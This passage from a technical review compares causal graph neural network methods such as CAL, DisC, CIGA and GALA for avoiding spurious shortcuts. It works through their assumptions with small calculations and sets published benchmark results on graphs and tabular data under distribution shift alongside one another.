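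The exchange also depends on the model dividing the graph correctly. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens if the model mistakes the base for the cause. In its example there are two labels, and the motif points to the wrong label in 25% of graphs and the base in 15%. The exchange now keeps each base with its label and gives it a random motif. In the new graphs the base still points to the wrong label in 15% of cases, but the motif does so in 50%, which is no better than chance. The exchange has therefore removed the link between the cause and the label, and left the shortcut in place.

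### CAL: averaging over the shortcuts

Causal Attention Learning (CAL) applies the adjustment formula from the acid-drug example, with the shortcut subgraph in the role of aspirin. Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, write it as

$$P(Y \mid do(C)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid C, s)\, P(s)$$

where C is the causal subgraph, s runs over the shortcut subgraphs and Y is the model's prediction.

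They test CAL on their own set of 8,000 graphs, each of which combines a motif (house, cycle, grid or diamond) with a base (a tree or a type of random network). At a bias of 0.9, 90% of the houses stand on trees, but only 10% of the other motifs do, so trees make up 30% of all bases. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 95% when a house stands on a tree and 55% when it stands on a random network. The average over the houses in the training data is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55 = 91%. With the weights from the adjustment formula, it falls to 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 55 = 67%, so the model can no longer get a low loss by doing well only on houses on trees.

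CAL puts this into practice by giving every node and edge two attention scores that add up to one, a causal score and a shortcut score. Two sets of GNN layers then process the same graph, one with each kind of score as weights, and produce a list of numbers for each part. The loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{sup} + \lambda_1 L_{unif} + \lambda_2 L_{caus}$$

$L_{sup}$ is low if the causal part predicts the label. $L_{unif}$ is low if the prediction from the shortcut part gives every label the same probability. To include the average over shortcuts in training, CAL adds the numbers for the causal part to those for the shortcut part of another, randomly chosen graph. $L_{caus}$ is low if the sum still predicts the label of the graph that the causal part came from.

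The middle term is a poor fit for shortcuts. In the biased training data, a tree is good evidence for a house, so a part of the graph that carries no information about the label is irrelevant rather than a shortcut. The term does not stop a model from counting the tree as causal.

With a simple GNN called a GCN, CAL raised accuracy at a bias of 0.9 from 86.0% to 93.3%. The pattern of errors is better evidence that CAL reduced the use of the shortcut. Most of the GCN's errors came from mistaking other motifs on trees for houses, as expected from a model that relies on the tree. With CAL, errors were much less concentrated there.

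According to *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (2023), the adjustment formula requires every treatment to occur at every value of the confounders, a condition called positivity. The confounders must also be recorded, as aspirin was in the hospital. CAL has no record of which nodes belong to the motif, so it has to estimate both parts from the graph. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as a general difficulty with using the formula in machine learning. The causal feature is unobserved, so researchers redefine it as information the model extracts from its input.

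CAL and DIR also assume different causal graphs. In DIR's, the motif and the base produce the input graph, and the motif produces the label. In CAL's, the input graph produces the motif and the base, and these produce the model's prediction. Sui and colleagues call the shortcut a confounder, but the common cause in their causal graph is the input graph. The do-operator in CAL therefore refers to a change inside the model's computation. We can use it to work out what the model would predict if the base were different, but not what a molecule would do if a chemist changed it.

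### DisC: learning the easy part first

DisC trains its shortcut branch to predict the label as well as it can, whereas CAL trains its shortcut branch to be uninformative. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), who introduced DisC in *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*, assume that a shortcut is easier to learn than the cause. A model that concentrates on whatever is easiest should then learn the shortcut, and the examples it gets wrong should be those where the shortcut fails.

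Fan and colleagues test mainly on pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They divide each picture into at most 75 patches, which become the nodes of a graph, and connect neighbouring patches by edges. At a bias of 0.9, for instance, 90% of the zeros have a red background, and the rest have a random colour. In the test graphs, colour is unrelated to the digit.

DisC first gives each edge a probability c of belonging to the causal subgraph, and 1 − c of belonging to the shortcut subgraph. Two GNNs, or encoders, process these subgraphs, and each has a classifier of its own. The shortcut encoder trains with a loss that magnifies what it already does well:

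$$GCE = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where p is the probability it assigns to the right label. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies the influence of each example by $p^q$. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The encoder therefore learns mainly from the easy examples, the red zeros, and largely ignores a zero on green.

The causal encoder receives the opposite emphasis. DisC weights each example by

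$$W = \frac{\text{shortcut loss}}{\text{causal loss} + \text{shortcut loss}}$$

For a red zero, the shortcut classifier might have a loss of 0.1 and the causal classifier 0.9. The weight is 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1. For a green zero, the losses might be 2.3 and 0.7, which gives a weight of 2.3 / (0.7 + 2.3) = 0.77. The green zero counts almost eight times as much. Since its colour is misleading, the causal encoder can classify it correctly only by the digit's shape.

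Later in training, DisC also combines the causal encoder's output for one graph with the shortcut encoder's output for another. It trains the causal classifier to predict the first graph's label from this combination, and the shortcut classifier to predict the second graph's label.

| Colour bias | GCN, standard training | GCN with DisC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50.4% | 82.6% |
| 0.9 | 29.0% | 78.1% |
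| 0.95 | 13.5% | 63.5% |

These are the largest improvements of the four methods, and they hold for colours that never appeared in training, where DisC scored 77.7% at a bias of 0.9. An earlier image method that also reweights and exchanges, but doesn't divide the graph, reached 56.7%, so dividing the edges seems to matter. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because DisC divides only the edges, so both encoders still receive the colour of every patch and the causal one has to learn to ignore it.

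DIR scored about 10% on the same graphs, no better than guessing among ten digits. Fan and colleagues blame its ordinary loss and the fixed share of edges it treats as causal. But a model that relied entirely on colour and a model that had learned nothing would both score 10%, so we can't tell from the score how DIR failed.

#### When the shortcut is harder to learn

The same procedure can do damage if the cause is easier to learn than the shortcut. In an invented set of 100 graphs with two possible labels, the motif points to the right label in 80 graphs and the base in 60, independently of each other. If the motif is easier to learn, the shortcut encoder learns it and gets 80 graphs right and 20 wrong.

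Suppose the weights are again 0.1 for the graphs where the motif is right and 0.77 for those where it is wrong. The 80 graphs where it is right then count for 8, and the other 20 count for 15.4. In the weighted data, the motif is right only 34% of the time, while the base is still right 60% of the time. The causal encoder therefore learns from data in which the base, the shortcut, predicts the label better than the motif does.

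Chen, Bian and colleagues tested DisC on artificial graphs with three labels. When the cause predicted the label more reliably than the shortcut (strengths of 0.8 and 0.6), DisC scored 60.5%, with large differences between runs, and standard training scored 77.3%. This fits the explanation above but doesn't confirm it, because DisC also did worse when the shortcut was stronger, scoring 45.1% against 51.4% for standard training. The researchers suspect that DisC destroys too much of what the model has learned and works only for shortcuts in the node features, such as colour.

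A shortcut's reliability also doesn't determine how easy it is to learn. In the coloured pictures, the digit determines the label completely and the colour doesn't, yet the GNNs learned the colour first. To check whether DisC's assumption holds, a user would need to know which feature their particular network learns faster, and this could vary between networks.

### CIGA: what graphs with the same label have in common

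CIGA, the method from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, searches for the part of a graph that is most similar across graphs with the same label. They consider shortcuts that arise through the influence of either the causal part or the label. In both cases, the environment also influences the shortcut.

The distinction matters for methods that use an information bottleneck, which keep as little of the graph as possible while still predicting the label. If the label influences the shortcut, the shortcut can contain information about the label that the causal part lacks, so a bottleneck may keep some of the shortcut. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the graph version of this approach works only when the shortcut depends on the causal part.

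CIGA's own assumption is

$$H(C \mid Y) \le H(S \mid Y)$$

H is the entropy, a measure of how much something varies. The assumption is that, among graphs with the same label, the causal part varies no more than the shortcut. Spurious-Motif satisfies this by design. Even at b = 0.9, every graph labeled "house" contains a house, but one in ten has a base other than a tree. The test therefore cannot show what happens when the assumption is false.

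A first GNN selects a subgraph, and a second predicts the label from it. In addition to the usual loss, CIGA compares the selected subgraph with one from another graph with the same label and with several from graphs with other labels. It maximises

$$\log \frac{e^{\phi(h,\,h^+)}}{e^{\phi(h,\,h^+)} + \sum_i e^{\phi(h,\,h_i^-)}}$$

where h is the list of numbers for the selected subgraph, $h^+$ the list for the one with the same label, $h_i^-$ the lists for the others, and φ measures how similar two lists are. Suppose the similarity is 2 for the pair with the same label and 0 for a single comparison with another label. The fraction is then 0.88. If both similarities are 1, it is 0.5. Selecting the house gives a high value for any two graphs labelled "house", whereas selecting the base gives a lower one whenever the two bases differ.

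This works only if the size of the causal subgraph is known. Without a size limit, CIGA could select the whole graph, since that also contains the house. A second version, CIGAv2, therefore also rewards the model when the leftover part predicts the label, as long as it predicts no better than the selected part. Leaving the tree out of the selection then increases the reward, because the tree makes the leftover part more predictive.

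On Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, CIGAv2 scored 63.4%, standard training 49.6% and DIR 41.9%. DIR was almost eight points below standard training, but in Wu and colleagues' experiment it was six points above. The two groups trained different networks, and DIR's scores varied by about nine points between runs in the later experiment, so neither ranking is very reliable. A model trained on shuffled data, with no difference between training and test graphs, reached 88.7%.

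### Gains without a shortcut

DIR, CAL and CIGA all have published scores on training data without the shortcut. If these methods only avoided the shortcut, they would not help there.

| Method | No shortcut: standard training | No shortcut: with the method | Bias 0.9: standard training | Bias 0.9: with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | 43.0% | 47.0% | 33.6% | 39.9% |
| CAL, with a GCN | 90.9% | 95.1% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
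| CIGAv2 | 59.5% | 77.3% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

DIR gained 4.0 points without the shortcut and 6.3 with it. CAL gained 4.2 points without it and 7.3 with it. CIGAv2 gained more without the shortcut (17.8 points) than with it (13.8). A large part of each improvement at a bias of 0.9 may therefore be largely unrelated to the planted correlation.

Some of this has a favourable explanation. The test graphs in Spurious-Motif have larger bases than the training graphs, and a method that finds the motif should be less affected by the change. A gain of this kind would still be a sign that the method had found the causal subgraph. But DIR chooses edges poorly, which makes this explanation hard to believe for DIR, and extra layers or a better-suited training procedure could also raise a score. The same check isn't possible for DisC, because Fan and colleagues' main results start at a bias of 0.8. DisC's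 gain does grow from 32 points at a bias of 0.8 to 49 points at 0.9, as expected if it works against the shortcut.

### The same data from two different causes

Chen, Bian and colleagues prove that without environment labels or further assumptions, no method can reliably tell the causal subgraph from the shortcut. Their example has two environments, such as two laboratories that contribute 1,000 graphs each. The motif determines the label apart from some noise, and the base correlates with the label to a different degree in each laboratory.

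| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif points to the wrong label | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Base points to the wrong label | 100 | 300 | 400 |

If each graph is labeled with its laboratory, the data show that the motif is equally reliable in both laboratories and the base isn't. Without the labels, only the last column remains, and there the motif and the base look the same. Suppose instead that the base is the cause, with 200 errors in each laboratory, and the motif is the shortcut, with 100 and 300. If their errors are independent within each laboratory, the combined data are identical to those in the first case, so a method that correctly selects the motif in the first case will wrongly select it in the second.

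As with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, neither more data nor a larger network would help. A method also can't solve the problem by guessing which graphs belong to which laboratory, because it would have to guess from the same combined data. MoleOOD, which infers environments this way, scored 49.9% on the artificial graphs, compared with 77.3% for standard training.

Chen, Bian and colleagues propose two assumptions to make the problem solvable. The first is that the training data include environments in which the shortcut's relation to the label differs while the cause's relation stays the same. If the base had made 100 errors in both laboratories, we could not have identified it as the shortcut even by knowing the laboratories' names. The second is that either the cause is stronger than the shortcut in every environment, or the shortcut is stronger in every environment. The example in the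 table violates this assumption, because the base is the better guide in laboratory A and the worse one in laboratory B.

The two assumptions are still not enough to identify the cause. In one possible case, the motif is the cause and predicts the wrong label in 20% of graphs in both laboratories, while the base is wrong in 30% in one and 40% in the other. In another, the base is the cause and is wrong in 35% in both, while the motif is wrong in 10% in one and 30% in the other. Both assumptions hold in each case, and the motif always predicts the label better. But the combined data are again identical, with error rates of 20% for the motif and 35% for the base. Choosing correctly also requires knowing whether the cause or the shortcut predicts the label better, and CIGA assumes that the cause does.

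Their own method, GALA, is meant to work in both situations. It first trains a helper model in the standard way and divides the training graphs into those the helper gets right and those it gets wrong. Like CIGA, it then looks for a subgraph shared by graphs with the same label, but it takes one graph from each group. If the helper relies on trees, it will get a house on a tree right and a house on a wheel wrong. These two graphs share the house but not the base.

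The table gives accuracy on artificial graphs with three labels. The numbers at the top are the strengths of the cause and the shortcut in training.

| Method | Cause 0.8, shortcut 0.6 | Cause 0.8, shortcut 0.9 | Cause 0.7, shortcut 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.3% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| GREA, which exchanges subgraphs as DIR does | 82.9% | 50.3% | 39.0% |
| GSAT, an information-bottleneck method | 80.5% | 48.6% | 36.6% |
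| CIGA | 84.0% | 57.9% | 43.6% |
| GALA | 84.3% | 76.4% | 72.5% |

CIGA works well when its assumption holds but loses nearly all its advantage in the last column, where the assumption is false. GREA and GSAT fall below standard training once the shortcut is stronger than the cause. GALA's results are much better, but it is still subject to the limit, because the combined data alone don't contain the answer. Its theorem also requires that the helper's mistakes separate the graphs where the shortcut holds from those where it fails, and that all causal subgraphs have the same known size. Designers of artificial graphs can arrange both conditions, but a chemist with a new set of molecules couldn't check the first without already knowing which part is the shortcut.

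### From motifs to molecules

Researchers who plant a shortcut in a dataset know the true cause, which they seldom do with real data. They can strengthen the shortcut in small steps, see whether a method's errors increase with it, and compare the edges the method selects with the correct ones. If a method fails on synthetic graphs built from house and tree shapes, where its assumptions hold by design, there is little reason to trust it on patient or drug data.

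Success on graphs with planted shortcuts is harder to carry over to real molecules. Sui et al. and Fan et al. both illustrate their methods with molecules that cause mutations. In their account, a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms is the cause, and the carbon rings that often accompany it are the shortcut. This resembles a planted graph in which a house motif is attached to a tree base, except that the motif there determines the label regardless of the base. If a ring changes how the group attached to it reacts, the ring is part of the cause, and a method that disregards it will make worse predictions about new molecules.

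Exchanging parts is also harder to interpret for molecules than for motifs. Sui and colleagues note that pieces of molecules can't be freely recombined, because atoms form only a certain number of bonds. CAL therefore adds lists of numbers that represent the parts instead of building new graphs, and DisC exchanges such lists. The resulting combination may not correspond to any possible molecule, and nobody has measured its effect. The method assumes that the label would stay the same, but a chemist would want to find out whether it does.

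Mesinovic and colleagues propose separating "causally-inspired" architectures from "causally-validated" discoveries. Given the results on planted shortcuts, all of these methods belong in the first category. To causally validate a claim about mutations, someone would have to make the molecule with the group replaced and the rings unchanged, and test whether it still causes mutations.

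## Real changes of data source: do causal methods predict better?

Making altered molecules and testing each one is slow, so researchers use an easier check in most evaluations on real data. They train a model on data from one source, test it on data from another, and compare the causal-aware method with standard training. They sort existing data by laboratory, year, region or type of molecule, so the shift is whatever already differs between the groups, not a shortcut the researchers planted.

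In the largest comparison on tables of data about people, standard training with all the available features predicted best. On graphs, some causal-aware methods score a few percentage points higher than other methods, but mostly in tests run by their own designers.

### How the benchmarks split their data

DrugOOD, a benchmark for drug discovery, takes measurements from the public database ChEMBL and groups them by assay (the laboratory test that produced them), by molecular size, or by scaffold (the ring structure at the molecule's core). A model is trained on some groups and tested on others. With a random split, most test molecules would closely resemble molecules in the training data, as the structures in PDBbind did.

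The GOOD benchmark covers more kinds of graph, including citation networks, networks of gamers and linked university web pages. It has two kinds of shift, which Guo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs*, define for node features X, edges A and labels Y:

$$\text{covariate shift:}\quad P_{train}(X, A) \neq P_{test}(X, A)$$

$$\text{concept shift:}\quad P_{train}(Y \mid X, A) \neq P_{test}(Y \mid X, A)$$

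Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, while concept shift is a change in the answer that goes with a given input. The same change of data source can be either one, depending on which variables are recorded. If the two invented hospitals record aspirin use, only the mix of patients differs between them, which is covariate shift. If they don't, the risk for users of the acid drug goes from the lower value to the higher one when the hospital changes, which is concept shift.

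GOOD's shifts are not purely natural. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CGRL* that the benchmark's designers deliberately construct both kinds of shift. Some of its graphs are also artificial.

### Margins on graphs

*Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests IRM and V-REx, the two general invariance methods from the previous section, and two methods of its own, CIA and CIA-LRA. The table gives average accuracy in new environments on two citation networks, a set of web pages and one artificial data set.

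| Method | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.7% | 59.6% |
| IRM | 57.6% | 59.5% |
| V-REx | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| CIA | 59.7% | 60.9% |
| CIA-LRA | 61.9% | 63.0% |

IRM and V-REx made almost no difference. CIA-LRA gained 4.2 points under covariate shift and 3.5 under concept shift. If the gain came from ignoring relations that change, we would expect it to be larger under concept shift, although the two settings may differ in other ways.

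Changing the network architecture can also improve predictions in new environments, without any causal assumption. Guo and colleagues compared a GCN, which combines neighbours with fixed weights, with a GAT, which learns attention scores for weighting each neighbour. In new environments, the GAT did better on 10 of 11 GOOD data sets, significantly on 7. On one citation data set, its accuracy in new environments was 5.1% higher in relative terms. CAL also uses attention scores, so part of its advantage over a plain GCN may come from attention rather than the causal assumption.

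Lu and colleagues report that CGRL, the most recent method here, outperforms strong competitors under several kinds of shift. They argue that earlier methods, by forcing a model to treat all environments alike, may also remove local information it needs to tell neighbouring nodes apart. In one experiment, they trained a standard GCN and an earlier causal method, CaNet, on papers with many citation links and tested them on papers with few. In both models, the amount of information that the nodes' representations carried about the labels fluctuated throughout training, whereas it stabilised without the shift.

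Results on images and other data are similar. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most methods do no better than standard training on WILDS, a collection of real shifts such as new hospitals, but that its own causally inspired method does better than standard training on almost all the data sets tested. Wang and colleagues report much the same for graphs, where the earlier methods fail and their new one works. I'd put more weight on comparisons by people with no method of their own to promote.

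### Nine graph models on seven data sets

Job, Tao and colleagues (2025) report in the abstract of *Causal integration in graph neural networks toward enhanced classification* that causality-enhanced GNNs "consistently outperform" traditional ones in classifying graphs. They tested four standard GNNs, three versions with CAL added, and two models that rely on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The seven data sets cover molecules, proteins, citations, film casts and online discussions.

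The accuracy figures do not support this. Each version with CAL has a direct counterpart without it, which allows 21 comparisons.

| Network | Data sets on which CAL helped | Average change with CAL |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2 of 7 | −1.3 points |
| GAT | 5 of 7 | −0.4 points |
| GIN | 2 of 7 | −2.3 points |

CAL was ahead in 9 of the 21 comparisons, and its largest gain was 1.2 points. The averages depend heavily on Mutag, a set of only 188 molecules, where adding CAL to a GIN lowered accuracy by 13 points. Without Mutag and the two citation networks, where the task is to classify nodes, CAL was ahead in 7 of the remaining 12 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.1 points. In a further test on three data sets with more than two labels, it was ahead in 2 of 9 comparisons and tied in one.

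More importantly, Job and colleagues divided each data set at random into five parts and tested on each part in turn, so the data source never changed. A method for avoiding shortcuts can do little to improve predictions when the shortcuts still work in the test. The study's disappointing figures are therefore not evidence about whether CAL helps when the data source changes. Job and colleagues also trained every model for 20 rounds, whereas CAL's designers had used 100, which may have worsened CAL's results.

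In this study, anything that receives a high causal attention score counts as causal. Job and colleagues themselves conclude that attention or mutual information alone is not enough to infer causes accurately.

### Causal features in sixteen tables

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses tabular data, in which every feature has a name and people can judge whether it is a cause. The 16 tasks include predicting diabetes, income, voting and death in hospital. Each data set is divided into environments, for example by region, school or race, and a model is trained on some and tested on others.

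Nastl and Hardt used published research to sort the features of each task. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. Arguably causal features also include those whose effect on the outcome is merely plausible, or where the influence may run both ways. In the diabetes task, education and former smoking are causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also increase a patient's weight. High blood pressure is anti-causal, because diabetes contributes to it.

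| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Lead in children's blood | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The main results come from about 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, the best model with all features was, up to statistical error, at least as accurate as the best model with either causal selection, both in the training environments and in new ones. Models with the arguably causal features did better than those with the causal features. The size of the differences varied widely. In new environments, the best model beat a constant guess by roughly one percentage point for diabetes and about twenty for income.

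In 7 tasks, models using all features lost significantly less accuracy in a new environment than models using causal features. The causal model lost less only when predicting death in hospital. It predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone, so it had learned few relations that could fail elsewhere.

Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environments in all five tasks that had anti-causal features. This was surprising because, on their own, anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new environments.

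Methods that search for invariance automatically did not help either. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM, a version of V-REx and three related methods never improved on standard training with the arguably causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes from data usually found none. One listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, and another listed being born in South Dakota as its only cause.

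These results depend on human judgement about which features are causes, and the causal selections are very small. A selection of five features out of 7,491 is bound to miss some real causes of death. Nastl and Hardt therefore repeated the tests with single features added or removed, and also tried 500 random selections for most tasks. The one clear exception was a task predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly, where accuracy at new schools rose when they removed the skill being tested from the features. The skill certainly affects whether the answer is right, so removing a cause improved accuracy. The mix of skills differs greatly between schools, so one possible reason is that the new schools tested skills that were rare in the training data.

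*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) describes a similar trade-off between understanding and predicting. Its algorithm selected more causal features than the standard version on four of six data sets from TableShift, the collection that supplied most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks.

### When dropping a feature pays

The theory behind causal features promises something quite specific. Suppose the features include every direct cause of Y and the rule that produces Y stays the same. Then, as Nastl and Hardt explain, a model of that rule has the smallest possible worst-case error:

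$$\theta_{causal} = \arg\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big]$$

Here Q runs over all the distributions that someone could produce by setting the features to any values, however extreme. A new region or a later year is usually a much milder change, and a model that protects against the worst case may lose accuracy for the sake of unnecessary protection.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, show this with a small synthetic experiment. They generate data from

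$$y = ax + s\, b^\top r + \text{noise}$$

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. In training, s = 1. In the test, s is either still 1 or has become −1, which reverses the relation between r and y. A regression on all features wins in the first case, and a regression on x alone wins in the second.

We can also calculate the error for the cases in between. Suppose r is a single feature with b = 1, x and r are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and there is plenty of training data. The mean squared error is then 1 + (1 − s)² with both features and 1 + s² with x alone.

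| s in the test | Error with both features | Error with x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (relation gone) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 (relation reversed) | 5.00 | 2.00 |

Dropping r improves predictions only if its relation to y loses more than half its strength. The threshold is nearly the same for the acid drug. At a new hospital, half the patients might use the drug while the overall risk is still 10%. Predicting 7% for users and 13% for non-users is then better than predicting 10% for everybody until the true gap between the groups has shrunk from six points to about three.

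However, the experiment tests stability rather than causation. If we read the equation for y as a structural causal model, r is a cause of y because it appears in that equation. The regression on x alone does better at s = −1 because the effect of r has changed, whether or not we call r causal.

Machlanski and colleagues use the experiment to explain Nastl and Hardt's results. In the three tasks with the largest gaps between models using all features and models using only causal ones, many non-causal features kept a stable relation to the outcome, while some of the causal ones, such as race and place of birth in the income task, changed the most. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misjudged the causes or lacked data on confounders. A third possibility is that a real cause has different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved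 results in Tennessee but much less in California.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say they don't dispute the theory, only how often its assumptions hold. In their synthetic experiments, too, causal features predicted better only when the shift was strong. They add that if environments differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best prediction for each kind is the same everywhere, so the best model that uses all features in one environment is also the best in the others.

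Some real shifts are probably large enough for causal methods to predict better. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes a hypothetical model trained to predict lung cancer risk in an observational study and then applied to a clinical trial, where the features correlate with one another differently. Causal constraints increase the model's error in the study but reduce it in the trial. Nastl and Hardt themselves name two promising cases, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside the hospital and deaths in hospital after a change of clinical information system.

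Users seldom know the size of the shift in advance, but a few labelled examples from the new environment can help. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this for linear regression. In its example, a model predicts skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. The causes of the cancer are safe to use, one symptom is not, and nobody knows whether another symptom is. One can train two models on the old data, one with the uncertain symptom and one without it, then use the new examples to choose between them.

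The number of new examples needed depends on the margin Δ, the difference in error between the candidates in the new environment. Kostin and colleagues prove that, with two candidates, any reliable procedure needs on the order of 1/Δ examples. That is roughly ten examples for a margin of 0.1 and a thousand for a margin of 0.001. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so fewer examples are needed in the cases where causal knowledge is most valuable.

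Learning a model with d features from scratch to within an error of ε takes on the order of d/ε new examples. If one candidate is good, the candidates can reduce this to the order of d in favourable cases. For 20 features and an error of 0.01, that is roughly 20 examples instead of 2,000, ignoring constants. The reduction also requires plenty of old data and a limited change in the features themselves.

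### Why invariance methods fail on graphs

Wang and colleagues offer a separate explanation for graphs. In their model of the data, a node's label depends on causal features of the nodes up to k steps away, while a spurious feature depends on the labels and on the environment:

$$Y = \tilde{A}^k X_1 + n_1 \qquad\qquad X_2 = \tilde{A}^m Y + n_2 + \epsilon$$

Multiplying by $\tilde{A}$ mixes each node's value with its neighbours' values, and multiplying by $\tilde{A}^k$ does this $k$ times. $X_1$ is the causal feature, $X_2$ is the spurious one, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are noise, and $\varepsilon$ changes with the environment.

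A GNN has to find out how many steps to look as well as which feature to use. Suppose it correctly ignores $X_2$ but mixes $X_1$ over s steps instead of k. Write $h_s$ for $\tilde{A}^s X_1$. The best weight for this feature in a given environment is

$$\theta = \frac{h_s \cdot h_k}{h_s \cdot h_s}$$

If s = k, the weight is 1 in every environment. Otherwise it depends on how the nodes connect, which differs between environments, so no single weight meets IRM's requirement in all of them. A model can therefore drop the spurious feature and still look unstable. Wang and colleagues prove that IRM and V-REx have several solutions on such graphs, some of which use the spurious feature. Both methods can find the right solution in the same model without a graph, because there is no number of steps to match.

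Wang and colleagues' fix, CIA, penalizes the distance between the representations of two nodes that have the same label but come from different environments. For example, two genetics papers from different years should share the features that make them genetics papers and differ in their other features, so representing them alike means dropping those other features. They prove that CIA finds the right features and the right number of steps, assuming the causal pattern for each label is the same in every environment.

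Unlike CIA, CIA-LRA does not need environment labels. It compares only nodes with the same label that are about two to six steps apart, because comparing nodes too widely can also erase causal differences. It gives most weight to pairs whose same-label neighbours are similar and whose other-label neighbours are different. Chen, Bian and colleagues' proof means that a method without environment labels needs a further assumption, and CIA-LRA assumes that spurious features change more than causal ones over short distances in the graph. Wang and colleagues observed this in their data, but a user with a new graph would have to check it again.

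The diagnosis is probably incomplete. The theorem shows that bad solutions exist but doesn't show that training leads to them. IRM also did no better on Nastl and Hardt's tabular data, where the problem can't arise because there are no neighbours.

### Reconciling the studies

| | Job and colleagues | Nastl and Hardt | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 7 graph data sets | 16 tables | 4 graph data sets |
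| Change of source | None | Regions, schools, groups of people | Environments from GOOD |
| What counts as causal | Parts with a high causal attention score | Features that research identifies as causes | What stays the same within a class |
| Result | CAL ahead in 9 of 21 comparisons | All features at least level in 16 of 16 tasks | Best new method ahead by 3.5 to 4.2 points |

Much of the conflict disappears once we set aside the study without a shift. The size of the shift is the most convincing explanation for the disagreement between the other two, since by the arithmetic, a model that drops features should do worse under mild shifts than one that keeps them. How the environments are defined also matters. In Nastl and Hardt's sepsis task, the environments are lengths of stay in intensive care. Removing the hospital's name, a non-causal feature, lowered accuracy, presumably because the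 same hospitals appear on both sides of the split. The name would not help at a hospital the model had never seen.

The choice of hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust, may explain some of the differences between methods. In invariance methods, one such setting controls how heavily unstable relations are penalised. Choosing it by accuracy in the training environments, as Nastl and Hardt did, favours a weak penalty, because unstable relations still help prediction there. GOOD instead used validation data from outside the training distribution, which gives these methods a better chance but assumes that such data exist. The choice of penalty can't explain Nastl and Hardt's main result, however, because a model restricted to causal features has no such penalty.

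*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) found that results also depend on how accuracy is measured. On real data sets, its causal method roughly matched other methods on average accuracy but had the best accuracy in the worst environment, which is closer to the advantage the theory predicts. Selecting models by a test of conditional independence also worked better than selecting them by validation accuracy.

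A weak baseline can exaggerate the gain from a causal method. Guo and colleagues' results suggest comparing new graph methods with a GAT as well as a GCN. Nastl and Hardt included gradient-boosted trees, which are hard to beat, among their baselines for tabular data. They also cite a large comparison on images by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in which no method systematically beat well-tuned standard training.

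Nastl and Hardt's result on tables doesn't directly refute causal graph methods, because they removed whole columns that people had judged non-causal, whereas CAL or CIGA has to learn which part of a graph to use. A closer graph equivalent of their experiment would be to train a GNN only on the atoms that chemists had marked as causing toxicity. I suspect this GNN would often predict less accurately than one trained on the whole molecule, because the remaining atoms also affect how the molecule dissolves and moves through the body.

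### Prediction after a shift and causal effects

Even clearly better predictions in a new environment would not show that a method had estimated a causal effect correctly. In Kostin and colleagues' example, the best model for predicting skin cancer may well use a symptom of the disease, provided that the symptom looks the same in both populations. The symptom is then a reliable predictor, although removing it would not cure the cancer.

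A poor prediction also isn't evidence against a causal relationship. Education can affect the risk of diabetes even if adding the patient's blood pressure to a model improves its predictions of the disease.

The acid drug example shows that a model can predict well in new hospitals without capturing a causal effect. Suppose that every hospital in a country has the first hospital's prescribing habits and none records aspirin. If models were tested in a hundred new hospitals, the one that predicts 7% for users of the acid drug and 13% for everyone else would score best in each. But a doctor who mistook this difference for an effect of the drug and gave it to all the non-users would prevent no heart attacks.

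## Question answering with causal graphs added to a language model

Doctors who want to know whether an acid-reducing drug prevents heart attacks are more likely to ask a language model than to train a graph neural network (GNN). Several groups have therefore tried adding a causal graph to the language model. Most of these systems contain no GNN. The graph stores statements taken from text, and a search program retrieves the relevant ones and adds them to the language model's input before it answers.

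### From passages to causal paths

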